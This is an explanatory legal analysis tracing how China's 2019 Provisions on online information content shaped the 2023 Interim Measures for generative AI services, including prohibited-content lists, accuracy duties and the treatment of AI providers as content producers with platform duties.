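# How China's 2019 online content rules shaped its 2023 generative AI measures

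## What did the 2019 rules require, and what came between them and the AI measures?

China's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem (the 2019 Provisions), in force since 1 March 2020, were written for websites and social media. They sort online content into classes and set duties for the people and companies that make, carry and use it. In July 2023, seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures), which made parts of the 2019 Provisions law for AI models, including those behind chatbots and image generators.

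### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the 2019 Provisions alone and led the work on the Interim Measures. It began in May 2011 as an office inside the state's propaganda system, set up to clean up the internet and manage online content, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a profile from a Stanford University project. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, authorised the reorganised office to manage online content and enforce the rules on it. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 confirmed the CAC as the primary regulator in that field, as The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) explains. The CAC also gained powers over data security and privacy.

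The CAC is unusual because it belongs to both the Communist Party and the state. Since 2018, official lists have placed it under the Party's Central Committee, as the office of a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Zhuang Rongwen, the director who signed both the 2019 Provisions and the Interim Measures, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

The CAC cannot pass laws. The national legislature does that, and the State Council issues administrative regulations. Individual agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below both and bind the public under China's Legislation Law. The CAC presents its own rules as departmental rules, but DigiChina notes some doubt about the label because the CAC is not formally a State Council department and a 2021 privacy law uses wording that may distinguish "CAC provisions" from ordinary departmental rules.

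The text of the 2019 Provisions reflects their low rank. Article 1 cites the Cybersecurity Law and other higher-ranking texts as their basis, and Article 35 leaves the punishment of platforms that spread banned content to those texts. A September 2019 draft set its own fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious content violations. The China Media Project compared the draft with the final version and found that the CAC had apparently removed these figures.

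### Aim, roles and classes of content

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019; title from one English translation) have 42 articles. The aim, set out in Article 2, is for government, companies, society and internet users to work together to promote "positive energy" and deal with illegal and unhealthy information, on the foundation of core socialist values. These are the official values that the Party promotes for the state (prosperity, for example), for society (the rule of law) and for citizens (patriotism). Before 2019, Article 6 of the Cybersecurity Law already committed the state to spreading them; the article is reprinted in Lanzhou University's handbook of internet rules, *网络安全法规摘编手册* (2021). "Positive energy" is a looser term, which the China Media Project defines as content that advances the Party's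 social and policy goals.

Article 41 of the 2019 rules defines three roles. A content producer is an organisation or individual that makes, copies or publishes online content. A platform is a service that transmits such content, and a user is anyone who uses the service. The roles depend on what someone does, so a newspaper and a teenager with a video account are both producers when they post.

Article 5 of the 2019 rules lists seven kinds of encouraged content, including material that spreads Xi Jinping Thought, explains Party policy, shows economic and social development in a positive light, promotes core socialist values, or presents a "real, three-dimensional" China to the world.

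Article 6 lists 11 kinds of illegal information. The political ones include opposing the basic principles of the constitution, subverting state power, damaging national unity, harming the honour or interests of the state, and defaming heroes and martyrs. Others would look familiar in many countries' laws, such as promoting terrorism, inciting ethnic hatred, spreading pornography, or violating someone's reputation or privacy. The list also includes rumours that disturb economic or social order and, as its last item, anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit.

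Article 7 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019) lists nine kinds of "unhealthy" information (不良信息, also translated as "adverse", "harmful" or "negative"). They include headlines that badly misrepresent the story, gossip about scandals, improper comment on disasters, sexual innuendo, gore, vulgarity, and material that might lead children to copy dangerous acts. The final catch-all is broader than the one in Article 6 because it covers other content with a bad effect on the online "ecology", without referring to any law.

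Several of the unhealthy kinds are milder neighbours of illegal ones. Pornography is illegal and sexual suggestion unhealthy; inciting ethnic hatred is illegal, while inciting discrimination against people from a particular region is unhealthy. Somebody therefore has to judge degree, and the class matters because the duties differ:

| Role | Encouraged content | Unhealthy information | Illegal information |
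|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Voluntary: make, copy and publish it | Must take measures to prevent and resist making, copying or publishing it | Must not make, copy or publish it |
| Platform | Voluntary: show it in prominent places | Must prevent and resist its spread, and keep it out of prominent places | Must not spread it |
| User | No specific duty | Must prevent and resist it | Must not post it |

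The 2019 rules ban illegal information outright. Their requirement for unhealthy information, which the law firm Hunton's summary calls "Information to Be Prevented," is closer to a duty to try to prevent it. Unhealthy information is banned only in prominent places. Article 11 forbids platforms to show it on home pages, trending lists, pop-up windows, default search suggestions, the front pages of app stores and other places that readily attract users' attention.

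### What platforms had to do

Platforms do most of the daily work. Article 8 makes each platform responsible for managing the content it carries. Article 9 requires it to have systems for registering users, managing accounts, reviewing posts and comments, monitoring content in real time, responding to emergencies and handling rumours. It must also appoint a person in charge of content governance and hire enough qualified staff for its size.

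Under Article 10, a platform that discovers illegal or unhealthy information must act against it immediately, keep the records and report to the authorities. These duties are the same for both classes, which narrows the difference between them in practice. Platforms have only a general duty to "resist" lurid clips, for example, but once a moderator finds one, the platform must act on it, keep a record and report it. Platforms must also run a complaints channel (Article 16) and write an annual report on their content work (Article 17).

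Article 12 is one of two articles that regulate the technology as well as posts and pages. It requires a platform that pushes content with a personalised algorithm to build a recommendation model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11. The model must keep out illegal information, restrict unhealthy information and keep it off prominent pages, and the platform must provide ways for staff to intervene and users to choose. The article applied content rules to the design of a model three years before ChatGPT, although recommendation models only ranked what people had already written.

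Article 23 forbids producers, platforms and users to use "deep learning or virtual reality" for activities that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, so it bans nothing that was lawful before. Deep learning is the technique behind most modern AI, including the face-swapping software then spreading in China. A month earlier, on 18 November, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator had issued more specific rules, the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019). Those rules banned using deep learning to make fake news and required labels on fabricated audio and video.

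### From recommendation algorithms to synthetic media

In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI) among the legal problems to address by 2025, and two sets of rules followed.

The CAC and three other agencies signed the rules on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Many of their content requirements repeat the 2019 Provisions (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations", fill front pages and trending lists with suitable content, and keep a database of features for recognising illegal and unhealthy information. Article 9 leaves the procedure for handling unhealthy information to the rules on the online content ecology. Article 2 also includes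 the "generative or synthetic" type in its definition of a covered algorithm.

The new element was the algorithm registry. Under Article 24, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use and a self-assessment report within ten working days of launch. The authorities must issue a filing number within 30 working days if the papers are complete, so the registry was formally a record of services rather than a licensing system.

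On 25 November 2022 the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry signed rules on "deep synthesis", meaning the use of deep learning and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which the AGORA database reproduces in English translation, gives makers of such tools duties much like those of a platform. They must check users' identities, review content, act on illegal or unhealthy information, keep logs, report to the authorities, and warn or suspend offending users. Under Article 10, the review now covers both what users type or upload and what the system produces. Providers must also label synthetic content that could mislead the public, manage their training data and join the registry.

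Article 23 of the 2022 rules defines a user as anyone who uses the service to make, copy, publish or transmit information. The first three of those verbs also define a content producer in the 2019 Provisions. The 2022 rules thus described a customer who made a synthetic image in the terms used for a content producer, and gave the company behind the tool the duties of a platform.

### Where the AI rules came from

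China's early rules on algorithms and AI all reflect concern over how people make and spread online content. This is the main finding of *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Sheehan traced terms in the finished rules back through state media and policy documents, and spoke to advisers who had helped draft them.

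China's rules on recommendation algorithms trace back to Toutiao, a ByteDance app that by 2016 was the country's most popular news app. In December of that year, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its readers. The *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship newspaper, replied within weeks that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. It ran three articles against recommendation algorithms on consecutive days in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. According to Sheehan, the main issue was control over which stories reach the public. The Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story in a newspaper or on a website, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software.

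Deepfakes became an issue in 2019 through a face-swapped television clip that went viral in February and an app called Zao that August. The 2019 Provisions belong to this early phase. Sheehan calls them and the audio-visual rules a "relatively crude preview" of what came in 2021 and 2022, and says the 2019 Provisions focused mostly on listing undesirable content. They gave users a right to choose, for instance, without specifying what that meant in practice.

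The rules also had sources other than concerns about content, and Sheehan's evidence for these varies in strength. It is strongest for the article that protects workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. A magazine exposé on food-delivery riders caused a public outcry in September 2020, and advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that this was the reason for the article. Sheehan reasonably infers that the antitrust regulator asked for the ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, since the ban was added after the draft, just as the regulator joined as a signatory. The term "deep synthesis" came from a May 2020 report by the research arm of Tencent, the owner of WeChat, which wanted a less ominous term than "deepfake". How the term reached the CAC's draft is unknown. The registry has several possible sources. One expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of the algorithms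 its agencies use, but a Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for a registry as early as 2016, and China has long kept registers of everything from construction projects to websites.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the deep synthesis rules were signed. Those rules already covered question-and-answer systems, but their drafters had not foreseen how capable or popular such systems would become, and the CAC began drafting new rules. It published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Sheehan (2023) judges in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the draft covered almost the same ground as the deep synthesis rules, with more emphasis on text and training data.

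The CAC approved the final version at an internal meeting on 23 May, six weeks after the draft came out. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), is dated 10 July and carries the names of seven agency heads, including the ministers for education, science and public security. The CAC published it on its website on 13 July, as Xinhua's *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023) reported, and it took effect on 15 August 2023.

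## Which content rules in the 2023 measures come from the 2019 rules?

The list of prohibited content in Article 4(1) of the Interim Measures comes mostly from the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. It overlaps with Article 6 of the 2019 Provisions largely because both lists draw on that law. Where the Chinese wording of the law and the 2019 list differs, the 2023 list usually follows the law. The influence of the 2019 Provisions is clearer in the Interim Measures' article on complaints.

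### Five lists of prohibited content

The oldest list is in Article 15 of the State Council's September 2000 regulation on internet information services (the 2000 measures), which forbids online services to make or spread nine kinds of content. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, publishes the regulation in Chinese and English. When the CAC wrote Article 6 of the 2019 Provisions, it kept six of the nine items word for word and left the closing catch-all almost unchanged. It reworded the items on rumours and personal rights, and added items on terrorism and the defamation of heroes and martyrs.

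Much of the new wording matches Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law, which bars everyone from using networks for certain purposes. In the Chinese text in Lanzhou University's handbook, the article uses the same phrases as the 2019 Provisions for promoting terrorism or extremism and for disturbing economic and social order. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 renumbered it Article 13, but its categories are unchanged in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

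The table compares the five lists. A dash means that the list does not name the subject.

| Subject | 2000 measures, Art. 15 | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 12 | 2019 Provisions, Art. 6 | April 2023 draft, Art. 4 | Interim Measures, Art. 4(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State power | Subverting it | Inciting subversion | Subverting it | Subverting it | Inciting subversion |
| Socialist system | – | Overthrowing it | – | Overthrowing it | Overthrowing it |
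| National security | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Standing of the state | Honour | Honour | Honour | – | Image |
| Terrorism, extremism | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnic hatred | Inciting | Promoting | Inciting | Promoting | Promoting |
| Violence, pornography | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falsehood | Rumours that disturb social order | False information that disturbs economic and social order | Rumours that disturb economic and social order | False information | False and harmful information |
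| State secrets | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Religious policy, superstition | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Gambling | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Heroes and martyrs | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Other content banned by law | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |

The Chinese wording settles most of the ancestry. Five phrases appear in the same order in the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures:

- 煽动颠覆国家政权、推翻社会主义制度 (inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system)
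- 煽动分裂国家、破坏国家统一 (inciting separatism or damaging national unity)
- 宣扬恐怖主义、极端主义 (promoting terrorism or extremism)
- 宣扬民族仇恨、民族歧视 (promoting ethnic hatred or discrimination)
- 暴力、淫秽色情 (violence, obscenity and pornography)

Only the phrase on terrorism appears in full in the 2019 list. On ethnic hatred, the 2019 list keeps 煽动 ("incite") from the 2000 measures, while the law and the Interim Measures use 宣扬 ("promote").

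The April 2023 draft was in some ways even closer to the law. Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun compared the Chinese texts of the draft and the final version side by side. The draft's list follows the same order as the law's, from subversion to economic and social disorder. But the draft left out the word "inciting" before "subversion", and the final version restored it. The word could matter when a user asks a chatbot about a failed coup, because the chatbot can describe the coup without inciting one.

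Two phrases in the final list are not in the law. "Endangering national security and interests, harming the nation's image" (危害国家安全和利益、损害国家形象) repeats Article 6 of the 2022 deep synthesis rules word for word. "Social stability" was in the 2000 list, but the CAC left it out of Article 6 of the 2019 rules. The phrase is so common in official Chinese that it may have no particular source.

The opening words of Article 4 also moved away from the 2019 Provisions. The draft required providers to respect "public order and good customs" (公序良俗), a phrase found in Article 4 of the 2019 Provisions. The final text replaced it with "ethics and morality" (伦理道德), the wording of the deep synthesis rules.

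### The laws that Article 1 names

Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists four laws as their basis. Three cover cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The drafters added the fourth, on scientific and technological progress, after April. An official question-and-answer text on the Measures lists the same four laws, and neither document mentions the 2019 Provisions.

This is weak evidence on its own, because departmental rules take their authority from higher-ranking texts and the CAC had little reason to cite another departmental rule in Article 1. Stronger evidence is that the Interim Measures cite two other departmental rules by title elsewhere, but never the 2019 Provisions. Article 12 cites the deep synthesis rules for labelling, and Article 17 cites the rules on recommendation algorithms for the registry. Article 9 does, however, borrow the term "content producer" from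 the 2019 Provisions.

The 2019 Provisions are also based on the Cybersecurity Law, along with the National Security Law and the 2000 measures. Fang Yu, an adviser at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, wrote in the *Legal Daily* in January 2026 that the Cybersecurity Law is the main higher-ranking basis for China's regulations and departmental rules on online content. Similar items in the 2019 and 2023 lists are therefore poor evidence that the later list came from the earlier one.

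### What the 2023 list leaves out, and what comes back

The 2023 list does not name heroes and martyrs, religious policy, cults, superstition, gambling or state secrets, but it ends with a reference to content that "laws and administrative regulations" prohibit. The English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) introduces the named subjects with "such as", which makes them examples of a larger class.

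Article 4(1)'s reference to laws and administrative regulations does not cover the 2019 Provisions on their own, because they are a departmental rule, but it does cover the 2000 measures, which Article 1 of the 2019 Provisions counts among "laws and administrative regulations". Article 15 of the 2000 measures covers gambling, state secrets, cults, "feudal superstition" and the sabotage of religious policy. The 2023 list does not include fortune-telling, but if a chatbot tells a user's fortune and the answer amounts to promoting superstition, the 2000 measures prohibit it, and therefore Article 4(1) does too.

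The 2000 measures don't mention heroes and martyrs, but since May 2018, Article 22 of the Heroes and Martyrs Protection Law has forbidden people to distort, defame or deny their deeds and spirit. Almost everything in Article 6 of the 2019 Provisions therefore applies to providers through higher-ranking law, but they have to look in several other texts to find it.

The April draft's list of prohibited content ended with content that "may upset economic order or social order", in AGORA's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The Cybersecurity Law and the 2019 Provisions tie disorder to false information or rumours. The draft did not, so its wording could have covered a true statement, such as an accurate answer about a weak bank that led customers to withdraw their money. The final version dropped the phrase and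 added a reference tying the list to existing law.

### Core socialist values in three wordings

The 2019 Provisions make core socialist values the foundation of online governance (Article 2) and a theme of encouraged content (Article 5). Neither article requires individual posts to express these values, so a video about bicycle repair can comply without mentioning patriotism.

The April draft required that AI-generated content "shall reflect" (应当体现) core socialist values. Hong Kong Free Press reported this requirement in the headline of its 2023 article *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values*. Read literally, the requirement applied to every answer, including a recipe or a few lines of code. It is hard to say how such content could reflect a value like the rule of law, and the draft did not explain.

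The final text says "uphold" (坚持) and applies the requirement to providing and using AI services, rather than to generated content as the draft did. A generated recipe, for example, now passes as long as nothing in it goes against the values. Sun and Zeng's comparison of the two versions, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, points out that the duty also appears to reach users, whom the draft's Article 4 did not mention. The 2019 Provisions already forbade users to post illegal information.

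"Uphold" is still vague. An answer that mocks patriotism may break no law, but the CAC could argue that a service giving such answers does not uphold core socialist values. The change removed the requirement that each output show these values, but the CAC could still object to output that goes against them.

The 2019 Provisions are only one possible source for the language on core socialist values. The Cybersecurity Law commits the state to spreading these values, the CAC's 2016 livestreaming rules require services to promote them, and Article 1 of the deep synthesis rules lists promoting them as an aim. Unlike these texts, the Interim Measures put the values and the list of prohibited content in a single clause.

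### Positive content and complaints

Article 5 of the Interim Measures, which was not in the draft, encourages the use of AI to generate high-quality content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". The Chinese phrase, 积极健康、向上向善, also appears in Article 8 of the 2019 Provisions, which directs platforms to foster an online culture with these qualities. But the phrase was stock CAC language before 2019. The whole expression about online culture already appears in the 2016 livestreaming rules, so the match does not show that the wording of Article 5 came directly from the Provisions.

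Article 8 of the 2019 Provisions imposes a duty on platforms, and Article 5 of the same text lists the preferred themes. Article 5 of the Interim Measures, by contrast, offers only encouragement and names no themes. Most of it concerns new applications of AI and cooperation between companies, universities and other bodies, and Sun and Zeng count it among three "pro-business" additions. A model can comply with the Interim Measures without working Party theory into its answers.

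The rules on complaints are better evidence of influence. Article 16 of the 2019 Provisions requires platforms to provide a convenient complaints channel in a prominent place, publish how to use it, deal with complaints promptly and report the result. The draft of the Interim Measures had a narrower channel for users, mainly covering personal information and output that infringed rights. Article 15 of the final version opened the channel to the public, which brought it closer to the 2019 model.

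The complaints provision in the 2023 measures combines wording from two earlier texts. The requirement to publish the procedure and the time limit for a reply (公布处理流程和反馈时限) comes from Article 12 of the 2022 deep synthesis rules. The closing words on public complaints and reporting the results (公众投诉举报并反馈处理结果) match the 2019 Provisions exactly and differ slightly from the 2022 rules. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law, which predates both texts, already required network operators to accept and handle complaints.

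### The missing class of unhealthy information

The term "unhealthy information" (不良信息) appears in neither the Interim Measures nor the April draft. Article 14 of the final version requires providers to act only on "illegal content". This breaks with the CAC's earlier algorithm rules and deep synthesis rules, which both took the pair "illegal and unhealthy" from the 2019 Provisions.

The Interim Measures' reference to laws and administrative regulations does not restore the 2019 rules' class of unhealthy content, which includes clickbait, celebrity gossip and vulgarity. Article 7, which defines that class, belongs to a departmental rule, and most examples break no higher law. One of the nine kinds in Article 7, incitement to regional discrimination, has a partial counterpart in Article 4(2) of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to prevent discrimination by region, among other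 grounds. But Article 4(2) covers bias that arises in training data, algorithm design or the running of a service, whereas the 2019 item covers posts that stir up hostility.

The deep synthesis rules, however, remain in force alongside the Interim Measures and still require chatbot providers to act on unhealthy information. In February 2024, a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, also reintroduced the category, defining it by reference to the 2019 lists.

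### From true output to effective measures

The draft had broader rules on truth than the 2019 Provisions. Its Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate" and required providers to take measures to prevent false information. The draft also prohibited false information whether or not it caused harm. The 2019 Provisions contain no general duty to be accurate. They cover particular kinds of falsehood, such as rumours that disturb public order and headlines that do not match the story.

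No provider could have met the draft's standard, because language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, a fault known as hallucination that developers can reduce but not eliminate. A chatbot that gave the wrong year for a battle would have put its provider in breach.

Article 4(5) of the final version instead requires "effective measures" to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content, taking account of the type of service. Article 7, on training data, changed in the same way. The draft required providers to ensure that the data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, while the final text requires effective measures to improve those qualities. Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. They think comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime probably influenced the revisions, though they do not trace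 this change to any one comment.

The prohibited item also changed from "false information" (虚假信息) to "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息). This brought the rule back towards the Cybersecurity Law and the 2019 Provisions, which prohibit false information when it does damage.

The Interim Measures do not define accuracy. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), CSET's translation of the TC260 document, uses agreement with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" as the standard. The "mainstream perception" part could favour an accepted view over a correct one.

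### Three outputs under the different lists

Suppose a chatbot generates an insult to a revolutionary martyr, a report of a dam collapse that never happened, and a wildly exaggerated headline for an accurate article about a new diet.

| Output | 2019 Provisions | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a martyr | Illegal: named in Article 6 | Not named, but hard to square with "reflect" | Not named, but prohibited through the 2018 law |
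| Invented dam collapse | Illegal if it is a rumour that disturbs order | Prohibited as false information | Prohibited if harmful as well as false |
| Misleading headline | Unhealthy: named in Article 7 | In breach of "true and accurate" | Not prohibited unless harmful; accuracy duty applies |

Both the 2019 Provisions and the Interim Measures prohibit insulting heroes and martyrs, but the Interim Measures do so less directly. A provider has to follow the reference to other laws in Article 4(1) to the Heroes and Martyrs Protection Law. The prohibition can also be inferred from the duty to uphold core socialist values, because Article 3 of that law calls the deeds and spirit of heroes and martyrs an important embodiment of those values. Article 4(4) of the Interim Measures also protects people's reputation and honour, though it may not apply to someone who died decades ago.

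The 2019 item covers spreading a rumour and disturbing order, which suits a false report of a dam collapse that has already reached an audience. A chatbot's answer may have only one reader. Article 4(1) of the 2023 measures forbids providers and users to generate false and harmful information, so a provider has to estimate the harm before anyone shares the text. That estimate also depends on the purpose of the request. A novelist who asks for a fictional news report of a dam collapse probably causes no harm and so falls outside the final rule, but the draft made no exception for fiction.

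The two sets of rules differ most on the headline. Under the 2019 Provisions, its producer must try to prevent it, and a platform must keep it off trending lists and front pages. Under the Interim Measures, a silly claim about a diet is inaccurate content, which the provider must take effective measures to reduce. If the headline told diabetics to stop taking insulin, it would be both false and harmful, so Article 4(1) would prohibit it.

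## What does it mean to treat an AI provider as a content producer?

Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes AI providers responsible as "producers of online information content", a term from the 2019 Provisions. Other articles give providers duties much like a platform's, so one company now has both sets of duties, which the 2019 Provisions gave to different parties. In reports of the main court cases on AI output, however, judges rely on the Civil Code and on copyright, competition and criminal law rather than on Article 9.

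### How the wording changed

The April 2023 draft, in AGORA's translation, made the company offering the service responsible as "the producer of the content generated by the product". The draft did not define a producer or list a producer's duties.

The final version uses 网络信息内容生产者, the exact term in the 2019 Provisions, and this links the word to the duties that producers already had.

The duty to prevent unhealthy information matters most here, because the Interim Measures do not impose it themselves. If Article 9 gives a provider all of a producer's duties, the provider must try to keep its model from writing vulgar jokes or gossip about scandals, even when they break no other law.

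The drafters also added the words "in accordance with law" (依法) without naming a law. The phrase may mean that every provider is a producer, with its duties set out in other laws. It could also mean that a provider has a producer's responsibility only where another law already imposes it. The broader reading is more natural, because Article 9 would add almost nothing under the narrower one.

The wording also does not specify how strict the responsibility is. A provider might be in breach as soon as its model writes a banned sentence, or only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The first standard would be much harder to meet for a company whose model answers millions of questions a day.

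### Making, copying and publishing

The 2019 definition of a producer uses the verbs make, copy and publish (制作、复制、发布). The Chinese list does not show whether a producer must do all three, and the English translation used for the Cyberspace Administration of China's text joins them with "and". But Article 6 uses the same verbs to ban illegal information. If the ban covered only people who did all three, someone could write and post terrorist propaganda without violating it, as long as they copied nothing. The verbs therefore make more sense as alternatives, and on that reading a provider that "makes" an answer is a producer even if only one person reads it.

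A separate question is whether showing an answer to one user also counts as publishing it. Cheng Xiao (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, examines this for defamation in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, using the example of a chatbot that falsely reports that an actor was punished for tax evasion. If someone other than the actor asked the question, the answer has reached a third party and counts as published. If the actor asked, it generally does not, because nobody else's opinion of the actor has changed.

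This test suits defamation law, which protects a person's standing with others, better than it suits rules that also protect political and social order. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids generating banned content, so a provider could break it without publishing anything.

The person who wrote the prompt may also be a producer. Under the 2019 definition, anyone who posts a chatbot's answer is a producer because they have published it. It is less clear whether someone who only types a prompt and reads the reply is one. Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines users as those who use AI services "to generate content", which suggests that users also help make the content. Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers but does not rule out a second producer.

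Cheng describes a Beijing Internet Court case that supports treating users as the makers of content. The defendant used an AI tool to turn another person's WeChat profile photo into an anime-style picture with bared breasts, and posted it in a photography group they both belonged to. The court called the software a tool, found that the defendant had decided to generate the picture, and held the defendant liable for damaging the other person's reputation. The ruling concerned only the user, so it does not show that the provider had no responsibility.

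Providers can also pass some duties to users by contract, since Article 9 requires them to sign service agreements with registered users. DeepSeek, for example, uses its terms to tell users who publish its output to check that it is true and label it as AI-generated. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, argue that users generally have duties to label and review output even without such terms.

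### A producer with a platform's duties

The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) concluded from the 2019 Provisions that ChatGPT is both a content producer and a platform. The Interim Measures reach much the same result for all providers, without using the word "platform":

| Duty | Who has it in the 2019 Provisions | Where the AI provider's duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Not to make illegal information | Producer (Art. 6) | Arts. 4 and 9 |
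| To prevent unhealthy information | Producer (Art. 7) | Art. 9, on the broad reading |
| To act on illegal content and report it | Platform (Art. 10) | Art. 14 |
| To discipline the people responsible | Platform, against producers (Art. 34) | Art. 14, against users |
| To set out users' rights and duties | Platform (Art. 15) | Art. 9 |
| To run a complaints channel | Platform (Art. 16) | Art. 15 |
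| To correct a generative model | Nobody | Art. 14 |

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as removing it and stopping its generation and transmission. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit their access, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities.

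The main extra step for an AI provider, compared with a platform, is retraining the model. Deleting a post removes that copy from the platform, but deleting a chatbot's answer does much less, because the model may give a similar answer to the next person who asks.

The draft was stricter on this point. It gave providers three months to prevent a repeat of any output that broke the measures, including inaccurate output, through retraining or similar methods. The final version has no deadline and covers only illegal content. The draft also required providers to suspend or cut off users who breached business ethics or "social virtue", such as through spam and online hype. The final version requires action only against illegal activities and allows milder steps, starting with a warning.

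Articles 9 and 14 are in some tension. Article 9 treats the provider as a producer, which must not make illegal content at all, but Article 14 gives it a platform's duty to act, which starts when it discovers the content. If a chatbot writes a passage promoting terrorism, and the provider finds it within an hour, blocks it and retrains the model, the provider has done what Article 14 requires. The Interim Measures do not settle whether it is still responsible under Article 9 for producing the passage.

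### Who punishes the producer?

The 2019 Provisions mostly leave it to platforms to discipline producers. Under Article 34, when a producer makes or posts illegal information, the platform must remove the content, report the case and take steps such as warning the producer, restricting its functions or closing its account. For serious violations, Article 39 also lets the authorities directly restrict a producer's online activity or bar it from the industry, in line with other laws.

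Article 34 is written for producers with accounts on somebody else's service. A company that runs a chatbot on its own website has no such account to lose. An app store can remove the company's app, and a chatbot inside WeChat depends on that platform, but many AI services need neither an app store nor a host platform.

Regulators penalise AI providers under Article 21 of the Interim Measures. They first apply the penalties in the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, or in other laws and administrative regulations. If none of these provides a penalty, the regulator can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, the regulator must order it to suspend the service. Police penalties and criminal prosecution are also possible.

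The 2023 draft added a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases and for refusal to make corrections. The final version dropped it, just as the CAC had removed the fines from its 2019 draft. The higher-ranking laws still allow larger fines.

Article 21 of the Interim Measures may also make AI providers easier to punish than ordinary producers. Article 34 of the 2019 Provisions covers only illegal information, so it does not require a platform to discipline a blogger for a vulgar joke. But if Article 9 of the Interim Measures includes the duty to prevent unhealthy information, a provider that ignores this duty breaks the Measures and could at least receive a warning.

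### Is the double burden justified?

Yao and Li argued in 2023 that the combined duties of a producer and a platform are too heavy for AI providers and would hold back the industry. Xu objected the same year that earlier rules, including the 2019 Provisions and the deep synthesis rules, had distinguished content producers from technical services. Chinese law has usually held producers directly liable for unlawful content, while a service that only carries other people's content is liable if it knew or should have known about the problem. An AI provider treated as a producer could therefore be directly liable for unlawful content and also have to carry out a platform's duties.

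The main reply is that a provider does more than carry content, because training and fine-tuning shape every answer. According to Cheng, people label the training data, and their choices affect the style, accuracy and safety of the output. Developers then choose the algorithm and training goals, which determine how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Cheng concludes that the output is the provider's own act, even though a user's prompt triggers it.

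Cheng therefore concludes that providers cannot use the Civil Code's notice rule, which protects an online service from liability for its users' infringements if it did not know about them and acts promptly once someone complains. Cheng still wants liability to depend on fault and accepts that users or outsiders who tamper with the training data may share the blame.

This answers Xu's point about merged roles well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about the burden. A newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, but an AI provider cannot check each of its model's answers by hand, though it can influence them through training and filters.

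Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, reaches a different conclusion for copyright. Xiong argues that China's AI rules fail to distinguish providing content from providing a service, which leaves courts unsure how to classify AI companies and why they should be liable. Xiong would keep AI platforms in the class of online service providers and apply the notice rule by analogy. If a particular prompt reliably produces infringing content, the required response could include changing the model's parameters.

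Cheng's argument from control also depends on who trained the model. Under Article 22 of the Interim Measures, a company that offers a model through a programming interface is a provider, and so is a company that builds a public app on it. A small firm with a homework app may so have the same producer responsibility as the model's developer, even though the firm never handled the training data.

*Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence to the Governance of Online Information Content* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a working group at Renmin University's law school, proposes a separate legal category for AI providers, with duties that depend on what each provider can control. A company that trained its own model would have the highest duty of care over training. One that retrained someone else's model would be responsible mainly for the retraining, and one that only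 used a third party's model could not be expected to fix that model. Companies that serve the public directly would have to monitor their users more closely than those that sell access to app developers.

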